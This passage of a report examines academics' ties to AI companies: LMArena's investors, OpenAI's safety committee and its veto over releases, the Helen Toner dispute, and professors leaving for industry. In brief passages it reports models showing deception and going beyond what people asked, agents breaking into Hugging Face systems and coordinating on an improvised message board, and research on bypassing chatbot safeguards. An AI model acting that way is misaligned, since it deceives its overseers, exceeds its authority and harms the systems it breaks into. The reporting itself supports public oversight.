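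The two sides disagree most about how much private testing helps. One passage of *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, and another at about 50 points for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical rebuttal, argues that the simulation behind these estimates used the wrong method and that the true effect is about a tenth as large.

New votes should correct a score that was high by luck, but they will not remove the advantage of a company that uses private tests to find the version voters like best, because voters will keep liking that version. A rule that lets everyone test in private also does little for a university lab that doesn't know about the rule.

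### What investors change

Singh and colleagues drew most of their data from the period when the Arena was still a university project, so investors did not cause the problems they found. The Arena's academic status had not protected its ranking from the influence of the companies it ranked. Singh and colleagues suggest that the organisers, who were short of time, may have made one concession after another to large companies.

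LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, co-led the second round. The university, where the project began, therefore profits if LMArena does well, which could make it awkward for a Berkeley researcher to criticise the company's ranking.

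Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that its sales reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, when the site had ten million visitors a month. Customers pay according to how much testing they do.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that companies test at most three variants at a time and that LMArena publish every score. When LMArena was a university project, these rules would have annoyed some large companies. Now that LMArena is itself a company, the rules could also reduce its sales and the value of its shares. A 0.2 percent stake in a company valued at $1.7 billion is worth $3.4 million on paper, and the founders presumably own much more.

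Arena's owners also have a reason to keep the ranking honest, since visitors might stop voting if they thought companies could buy a better place. But credit rating agencies had a similar reason before the 2008 financial crisis, and they still gave top ratings to many bad investments sold by the banks that paid them. Reputation is a stronger check when outsiders can find faults, so the data Arena publishes matter more now that it has investors.

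Safety testing raises the same problem, because a lab that dislikes its results can switch to another tester. Gray Swan runs a contest, also called Arena, in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. Frontier labs use the company's benchmarks to test models before release.

### The case for founders

Defenders of these companies argue that a paper rarely protects anyone until somebody turns it into a product. In 2023 Kolter's team showed that software could automatically find ways around a chatbot's safeguards. A hospital that wants to defend its chatbot against such attacks needs a supplier to update the defence whenever attackers change their methods. Research grants seldom fund this work, but customers will pay for it. Professors also helped found Virtue AI, which sells similar services.

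Founders can keep their university posts. Kolter still runs his department, and Liang still runs his centre. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, was also on the Carnegie Mellon faculty in May 2026, according to *Investing in Gray Swan*, a page by Wing, one of the company's investors. Students can learn from these founders how attackers behave outside the laboratory. But running a company takes at least as much time as the dual appointments that critics attacked in 2018, and a founder is less free to cut back when a student needs help.

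Public evidence that these companies make AI safer is limited. Gray Swan's figures come from a fundraising announcement, and they show that labs use its tests but not how often a lab has fixed or delayed a model because of the results.

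## What can an academic on an AI company's board or safety committee do?

An academic with the right seat can hold back a model that a company wants to release. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded Gray Swan AI, chairs a committee with that power at OpenAI. Most seats carry less power, because the holder has only one vote among several or can only give advice. Nearly all seats require confidentiality.

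### What a director owes the company

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before making decisions, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Courts also expect a board to monitor the business's most serious risks. After Blue Bell's ice cream caused a deadly listeria outbreak, a shareholder sued the company's directors, claiming that the board had no system for overseeing food safety, and in 2019 Delaware's supreme court let the suit proceed. Directors who ignored AI safety might face a similar claim.

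Directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty mostly to its shareholders. At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the company that sells ChatGPT, and each has its own board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's directors owe their duties to the foundation, its mission and the public it serves. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, so he has no duty to protect the company's profits.

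Directors can inspect records and question executives, which no outside professor can do. But they work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so a director who believes a false assurance has no reason to object. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer alleged that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on non-profits, testified that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

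Loyalty also includes keeping the company's secrets. When Ruth Haddow, the invented professor, worked as a consultant, she learned of a flaw that she could not mention to a parliamentary committee. As a director, she would still have to keep quiet, but she could press the board to delay the product until the company had fixed the flaw. If she sat on an advisory council, she could warn the company, but it could release the product anyway.

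Directors usually get paid, in cash or shares. The pay that Kolter received for 2024 covered less than five months.

### How OpenAI's committee gained a veto

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Six of its first nine members worked at OpenAI, including Altman, so the executives were largely advising on their own work.

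Kolter joined the board and the committee that August, while he headed Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. OpenAI (2024) praised his research on bypassing models' safeguards, which had produced methods that worked on ChatGPT.

In September 2024 the committee finished a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices, and OpenAI reorganised the committee. Altman left it and Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would now oversee launches "along with the full board" and have the authority to delay them. That wording left it unclear whose decision would stand if the committee wanted a delay and the board did not.

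In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted their terms. The California agreement gives Kolter's committee most of its formal power.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What could weaken it |
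|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company signs a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| Releases | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee has to know about the danger |
| Motives | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when they decide on safety and security | Outsiders cannot see how directors reach a decision |
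| The chair | Kolter stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives its safety information | He cannot vote there |
| Resources | The company provides staff and services that the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles disagreements | Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The terms still matter because OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before it materially changes those powers.

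Delaware also wanted the foundation to have more directors with no role at the company. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the foundation a year to find at least one such director besides Kolter.

### Has the committee ever delayed a model?

OpenAI's safety committee has held up model releases, though the public does not know which ones. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath at the Musk trial. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript.

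This is good evidence that the power is real, but it is harder to tell how much the delays achieved. A request to wait three days for a missing test result and a request to rebuild a model's safeguards would both count as formal delays, and a company has little reason to resist a three-day wait.

OpenAI has since held back two models without saying what part the committee played. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. When the model came out on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the new protections and acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but did not mention the committee.

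Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kolter's committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

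After the agent break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its safety committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident and getting regular briefings on new restrictions. OpenAI also locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). No public record shows that the committee ordered either step.

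The power to halt releases would have done little to prevent the break-in, because the agents did the damage during internal tests and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack. To prevent it, the committee would have had to use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models, and somebody would have had to tell it about the warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests within days. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about any of this.

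The committee may also have too few people. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A few part-time directors, one of whom runs a university department, can question the safety reports they receive but cannot search thousands of agents' logs for unreported problems.

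### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second foundation-only director. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He joined the foundation from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, and remains an adviser there.

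His appointment gives the committee a second technical expert. But if its other members have not changed and it decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano still need a vote from one of the other three, who all sit on the company's board. One of them, D'Angelo, also runs a company that is a major OpenAI customer. They must all set profits aside when they vote on safety, but that may be hard for a director who has just approved the company's sales plan.

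Unlike Kolter, who works at a university, Christiano has an outside job in government, which creates a different conflict of interest. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence policy. Christiano has promised to recuse himself at the government centre from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is a strong safeguard, but it prevents him from doing much of the work at the centre that made him valuable to OpenAI. A university loses less when a professor joins a board, because the professor can usually keep teaching and doing most kinds of research.

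### The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 while working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023 the center published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. One way is to send a costly signal, which is an action that would be damaging for someone who did not mean what they said.

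The paper, which one of OpenAI's own directors co-wrote, used AI companies as one of its examples and compared OpenAI unfavorably with a rival. It said that OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed this and pushed competitors to hurry. It praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage.

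According to The New York Times, Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. He argued that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. That is reasonable, since a regulator could treat a director's criticism as an admission by someone who had seen the evidence, even if she had used only public information. A director who thinks a launch was reckless can also raise the concern with the board first.

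Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to judge AI developers' intentions. In a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, she said Altman had responded by lying to other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that Altman admitted to being clumsy in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

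The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner voted to dismiss him. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. She has said that the directors had grown to distrust Altman over years and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, replied that an outside law firm had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety worries. Former directors again criticised Altman's honesty at the Musk trial in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

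Toner lost her seat after a failed attempt to replace Altman as chief executive, not because of the paper. D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman, stayed on the board. But publishing the paper did damage her position there. Both sides agree that Altman rebuked her for it and wanted her off the board. Her academic freedom at Georgetown survived. The university kept the paper in print, and she later led the center for a time.

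Few academic directors would need a further warning. A professor who has read about the dispute can avoid trouble by leaving the company out of a paper, and no reader would notice the omission.

### Anthropic's trust and Google's council

Anthropic gives outsiders a less direct kind of power through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trust can elect a growing share of the company's directors, up to a majority. The trustees, who own no Anthropic shares, cannot order the company to delay a model, but they can choose directors who would. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

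The trust has had few ties to universities. Its first five trustees ran think tanks, charities and research non-profits, and none was a professor. One of them, Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in 2026, had taught law at Stanford before he became a judge.

In 2019, Google appointed far more academics to a council that had far less power. Five of the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council worked at universities or research institutes. They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, but they would not be paid and could not block a product. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon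 withdrew, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Google dissolved it nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Google's council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Can halt it | Indirect, through the directors it elects | None |
| Academics | Kolter | None among the first five trustees | Five of eight members |
| Who can weaken or end it | The foundation's board, after notifying California's attorney general | A large supermajority of stockholders | Google |

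The academics on Google's council lent the company their reputations before they had influenced anything. The quarrel over James ended the council, but even without it, the members would have had only four meetings a year to understand one of the world's largest technology companies, and Google could have ignored their advice.

### Influence or a free voice?

Kolter's two formal delays are more than most academics achieve with a paper. An outside researcher usually tests a model after its release, when millions of people may already be using it, and then has to persuade the company to act. Kolter's committee sees the evidence earlier and can insist that the company act on it.

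In return, the public loses an independent expert. Few people know more than Kolter about how chatbots' safeguards fail, but a minister cannot ask him for a frank comparison of OpenAI's models with a competitor's. If he declined to answer, the minister would not know whether he was hiding bad news or doing his duty as a director. His silence about the delays in 2025 likewise kept critics from seeing that the committee was using its powers, and kept OpenAI from getting credit for letting it.

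Christiano's public statements suggest that a director can say more than the Toner dispute implied. When he joined the board, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He also warned of a real risk that people could soon lose control of fast-developing AI, with disastrous results that nobody could undo. Even in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem".

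OpenAI knew his opinions when it recruited him, and the foundation's announcement praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. It would be awkward for the company to complain about his opinions now. His warnings also apply to every frontier lab, so they give OpenAI's competitors no advantage, unlike Toner's paper, which named a rival that had behaved better.

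Neither Christiano nor Kolter has publicly said that a particular OpenAI model was too dangerous to release. They may never have needed to, if the committee got its way in private. But if the committee lost an argument, or learned that executives had misled it, a director could resign but would still have to keep the company's secrets, and outsiders would have to guess what had gone wrong.

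## How many AI academics leave for industry, and what follows?

About 3.4 percent of AI researchers at American universities were leaving for other employers each year by the early 2020s, up from 2.2 percent around 2010. Akcigit and colleagues calculated this from US Census job records, which end in 2021. The evidence for later years is mostly journalists' tallies and lists of names. These suggest that departures have sped up, but many of the listed professors are on leave and may come back.

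### What the job records show

Akcigit and colleagues started with the names and universities listed on research papers. For each author, they looked for a matching person near that university, then checked payroll data to see whether the person had worked there within two years of publication. They matched 63 percent of the author entries. Payroll records are especially useful because they still cover people who stop publishing, as many do after leaving universities.

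The 3.4 percent leaving rate covers more than professors who resign to join AI companies, because the study's definitions are broad. An AI researcher is anyone who has published mostly on AI or a neighbouring subject such as mathematical optimisation. Researchers whose best-paid job is at a university count as academics, including some doctoral students, and all others count as working in industry. A new PhD who joins a bank and a 60-year-old professor who moves to a hospital are therefore both counted as leavers.

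If 2.2 percent of a group left each year, a fifth would leave within ten years. At 3.4 percent, nearly three in ten would. Some return to academia, but about 70 percent of those who left were still in industry after five years. By 2019 industry employed 68 percent of AI researchers, up from 48 percent in 2001.

Younger researchers leave most often. Among those under 40, the yearly rate rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. After 2017, the growth came from moves to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Large companies had the data and computers to exploit it. Google turned 20 in 2018 and may have moved into the older group then, which could explain some of the change. OpenAI and Anthropic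 were too young to be in that group.

Industry pays top researchers far more than universities do. In 2021, a researcher at the 99th percentile earned $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 at a university, in 2015 dollars. The difference of about $1.5 million was five times what it had been in 2001, and it excludes unexercised stock options. For most researchers who leave, the difference is much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000.

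### What leavers publish

To find out how a move to industry changes an academic's work, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with others of the same age and field who moved to another university. They didn't use academics who stayed put as the comparison group because people who change jobs may be more ambitious, or unhappier, than those who don't. They used moves made between 2004 and 2018 and followed both groups from three years before the move to three years after it.

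Three years after moving to industry, the academics were publishing about 64 percent fewer papers than the comparison group's record would predict. They had 530 percent more patents, and their pay was 63 percent higher. If Ruth Haddow, the invented professor, would have published five papers a year after moving to another university, then by this estimate she would publish fewer than two after moving to a company.

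Researchers who left for industry got more than six times as many patents, but most researchers had few to begin with, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds. The chance that a leaver got any patent in a given year rose by 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 points.

The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the move, which makes it more likely that the move itself caused the change. But these people were not randomly assigned to companies. A professor who is tired of writing papers may choose a company for that reason, and would have published less anyway.

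Academics who leave may also publish less while still doing plenty of research. This is a problem for safety because a company can patent a new training method but has no reason to patent the discovery that its chatbot deceives people. If it doesn't publish that finding either, outsiders never learn of it. The average drop in publications across all AI research may overstate the drop in safety, though, because the professors who worked on safety at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, such as Roger Grosse and Anca Dragan, kept publishing there.

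In *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found from publication records that companies tended to attract researchers whose work was already widely cited, particularly in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. After the move, these researchers produced less novel work.

If researchers' work looks less original after they join companies, that could be because companies steer them towards products, but there are two other possible explanations. Companies may keep their most original ideas secret, which would make their researchers look less original than they are. They may also hire people at the height of their success, in which case the next few years would often be less remarkable even if those people had stayed at a university.

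### Why the counts differ

A rough count by The Atlantic in 2026 found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. That figure can't be compared directly with those from Akcigit and colleagues' study of 42,000 people. The Atlantic counted only professors at those four companies, regardless of when they arrived, while Akcigit and colleagues counted everyone who moved to any employer outside a university in each year.

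In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) also counted only professors, specifically those who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018.

| Count | Whom it covers | What counts as leaving | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | Published AI researchers in the US, including some doctoral students | Earning most of one's pay outside universities | Everything after 2021 |
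| Jurowetzki and colleagues | Authors of AI papers | Publishing under a company's name | Leavers who stop publishing |
| Gofman and Jin | AI professors in North America, 2004–2018 | Taking a job in industry | Students and junior researchers who leave |
| The Atlantic | Professors at four AI companies | Working there in 2026, even on leave | Every other company |

Leaves of absence complicate all of these numbers. In payroll data, a professor on unpaid leave who draws a company salary looks the same as one who has quit, until the university starts paying them again.

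Universities lose many more researchers at graduation than through resignations, which shrinks the pool of future professors. According to AI Index figures cited by 爱范儿, 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2011 and 41.6 percent to academia. By 2022, 70.7 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia.

If companies hire far more people overall, universities can lose more researchers to industry even while supplying a smaller share of its recruits. TechCrunch's *There's an AI brain drain in academia* cites an estimate by the investment firm SignalFire that graduates of top universities and people with doctorates fell from about 35 percent of AI hires in 2015 to about 18 percent in 2023.

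### Who went in 2026, and who is only on leave

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious award in mathematics in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. In the Washington Post report *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) describes this as the latest of several such moves. Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors who study how AI affects jobs since May.

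The Information, a technology news site, listed computer scientists who had left for industry. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, told the site that departures had risen sharply that year. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises the site's report in Chinese. The table includes some of the people on that list and others who the press reported had left.

| Academic | University | New employer and work | Status |
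|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI, safety | On leave |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley | Anthropic, pretraining | On leave |
| Chad Jones | Stanford | Anthropic, economics | On leave |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia | Anthropic, economics | On leave |
| Alexander Imas | Chicago | Google, economics | On leave |
| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | On leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta, superintelligence lab | Unclear |
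| Bo Li | Illinois | Meta | Unclear |

Six of the eight were on leave, and none had clearly resigned. Leave is easily mistaken for resignation. Nelson, for example, stepped down as chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department but kept his professorship. In *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab*, ktwu01 points out that Berkeley's announcement said he was stepping down to begin industrial leave. Koyejo and Li, who helped found the security company Virtue AI, both joined Meta in July.

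Both kinds of departure had happened at Harvard a little earlier. Yaron Singer left in 2023 to focus on an AI security start-up, according to The Harvard Crimson's *‘Hyped Just About Right’*, and Boaz Barak took leave to work at OpenAI the following spring.

Tenured professors at Stanford can take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Jones joined Anthropic at the end of June 2026, so Stanford may not know until 2028 whether he will return. Sarah Soule, the dean of the business school, told Business Insider that she worried about losing faculty to AI. Her head of communications objected to describing the departures as harmful and said that ties with industry complemented the school's mission.

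Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. The 70 percent figure from Akcigit and colleagues seems to support him, but it includes new PhDs and people who resigned outright, who had no university job to return to. Professors who still have a post may return more often. David Duvenaud returned to his after leading a team at Anthropic.

In the short run, a professor's leave can be harder on a department than a resignation. The university usually has to keep the post open and find somebody to cover the teaching, whereas after a resignation it can start looking for a permanent successor.

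### Why they go, and why some stay

Computing power is the reason mentioned most often for leaving, and it is an even stronger reason not to return. When Anca Draganjoined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 爱范儿. Gonzalez said that if he had industry's resources, he would find it very hard to give them up and go back to working with graduate students who had little equipment.

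Companies can also offer academics an early look at advances in AI. In the Lawfare article *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) note that lab staff use models months ahead of any available to the public. They add that at OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Economists who want to know how AI will change jobs therefore have good reason to want to work at a lab.

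But the economists may not be able to answer their biggest questions with the companies' data. Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research and left in May 2026, told Tiku that records of ChatGPT use won't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. To learn that, someone has to watch an employer redesign its work.

Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). That is more than a hundred times what the best-paid academics in the census data earned. The researcher had co-founded a start-up, and few professors will get such an offer, but shares in a fast-growing company can still be worth far more than a university salary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission,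 according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026).

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas have watched friends and colleagues leave for the AI industry, which they call the "Silicon Tower". They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what AI companies build. If most of the people who understand the models work for those companies, legislatures have to choose between advisers who know less and advisers who have an interest in the outcome.

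Others stay to teach. One New York University academic told Fortune by email that he had turned down many industry offers because responsible AI depends on first educating the people who will build it (*AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages*, 2025). Soule says universities let people pursue a question for years without pressure for a commercial result.

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said in May 2026 that he would never work for a big technology company. A friend on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. This is a secondhand report of one person's impression, but if the preference is common, governments may be less inclined to listen to professors who stay independent in order to advise them.

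Casper also argues that the possibility of a company job can affect people who never take one. He told Tiku that most of the people near his former office at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. A doctoral student considering such a job may avoid a project that would embarrass the company, and a count of departures would miss this effect if the student never joined.

### Students, teaching and open models

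To test whether departures harm the students left behind, Gofman and Jin traced which graduates later founded AI start-ups and compared universities that had lost AI professors with others. Students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was clearest when the professor had tenure, taught at a top university or worked on deep learning. According to TechCrunch, it was also worse when the university replaced the professor with untenured staff or people from lower-ranked universities.

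Gofman and Jin favor the explanation that the students learned less about AI. They also looked for local shocks, such as the decline of a city or university, that could drive away both professors and would-be founders, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result. The possibility that some students followed their professors into companies is harder to rule out. Those students would not have founded start-ups, even if they had learned a great deal.

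Start-ups are also a poor proxy for safety research, since a university could produce fewer founders but just as many people who know how to test a model. The same mechanism still applies, because a student who wants to learn how to look for deception in a language model also needs a teacher. Safety is a newer subject than deep learning, so a university may have only one or two people who can teach it.

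Some students told The Atlantic that their courses had suddenly stopped because the professor was on leave at an AI company. Doctoral students could lose more, since they depend on one adviser for ideas, introductions and letters of recommendation. Gonzalez said professors should learn in industry and bring what they learn back to the classroom. If most of them stay away, their students go through the interruption without getting that benefit.

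Universities still have applicants, but they may run short of supervisors. Zucker reports in *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students* that Naomi Saphra, who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, received an "avalanche" of emails from would-be doctoral students well before the December deadline.

The departures could also set back work on open models. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that the flow of talent to companies with closed models would weaken the West's ability to compete with China in open ones. Before Koyejo went to Meta, one of his doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jain worked on training methods for small open models before he joined Google DeepMind.

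This matters to safety researchers because so much of their work depends on models they can download and inspect. But many experiments can use a model from any country, so researchers would still have models to study if Western open models declined. Chayes's warning is also a forecast, and two examples are too few to show that open models have already declined. The loss of published know-how may be greater. Industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points between about 2000 and 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent.

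### Does safety gain when academics go inside?

The argument for moving to industry is that companies decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them, and that less capable people will make those decisions if no capable alignment researchers work there.

Tsimerman's move illustrates the argument well. He was a pure mathematician at Toronto, so OpenAI's safety staff gained one of the world's best mathematicians without taking anyone from academic safety research. Nelson's move to work on pretraining has less to do with safety, since that is the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. Even safety work can speed up a company's progress, because customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask.

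AI company staff can sometimes speak publicly as a group. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to a copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Among them were 533 people at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside their companies.

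People who have left are less hopeful. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that month. 不懂经's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), which discusses the interviews, says that they knew about the dangers when they joined, and that some joined because of them. It says they later lost trust in the companies' leaders, who listened carefully and promised changes but did not make them. Eight people who quit are bound to be gloomier than those who stayed, and someone who wins an argument inside a company may be unable to talk about it. But their complaint concerns the influence over company decisions that is supposed to justify joining.

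The public may also hear less from academics who leave. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Carson named no companies, so nobody can check this, but he chairs a political committee that Anthropic helps fund, which gives him some reason to speak well of the industry.

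Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, was confident that the economists at Google and Anthropic would push for the release of more data. She still thought it would be a loss if they could not speak freely, because few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust. Corporate and independent roles can also blur. In July, Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while working at Anthropic, which said he was serving as an independent expert.

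None of the studies or tallies above counts safety researchers separately, so they cannot show whether academic safety research is losing people faster than the rest of AI. A useful count would record where people came from and what they went to do. Tsimerman would count as a gain for company safety work but not as a loss to academic safety research, and Nelson would not be counted. Dragan would be harder to classify because she joined Google DeepMind but kept her group at Berkeley.

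## What happened when companies hired whole university groups?

In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre lost about 40 people to Uber and about half its project income, but it had rebuilt its staff by the end of 2016. Toronto and Oxford lost smaller groups to Google and kept the professors part-time, at least for a while. In the latest case, Meta hired a group of academics who work on AI safety and let them go about three months later.

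### Why take a group, and how?

A company that enters a field late can spend years finding specialists and getting them to work well together, which a university group has already done. William Whittaker, who ran another robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon, said in Popular Science's *Uber Powerful* that it took him ten years to make such people "and an instant for them to disappear".

A company can buy a start-up that the researchers own, sometimes one they formed in order to sell it. The owners split the sale price. The university gets money only if it holds shares or patents, or if the buyer makes a donation.

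A company can also hire a group's members one by one. It then pays no purchase price and doesn't need the university's consent, but it doesn't get the group's contracts or equipment.

Some companies license a start-up's technology and hire the people who made it, while the start-up continues without them. Microsoft did this with the AI start-up Inflection in 2024.

| Group | Deal | People | Price | What the university got |
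|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNresearch, Toronto, 2013 | Google bought the start-up | 3 | $44 million | Its professor stayed part-time |
| Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, Oxford, 2014 | Google DeepMind bought both start-ups | 7 | Undisclosed, perhaps tens of millions of pounds | A donation of at least £1 million; three professors stayed part-time |
| Robotics centre, Carnegie Mellon, 2015 | Uber hired the staff individually | About 40 | None, but high salaries | A $5.5 million gift |
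| Virtue AI, 2026 | Meta hired the founders and other staff | Three founders and part of their team | Undisclosed | No reported payment |

### The start-ups from Toronto and Oxford

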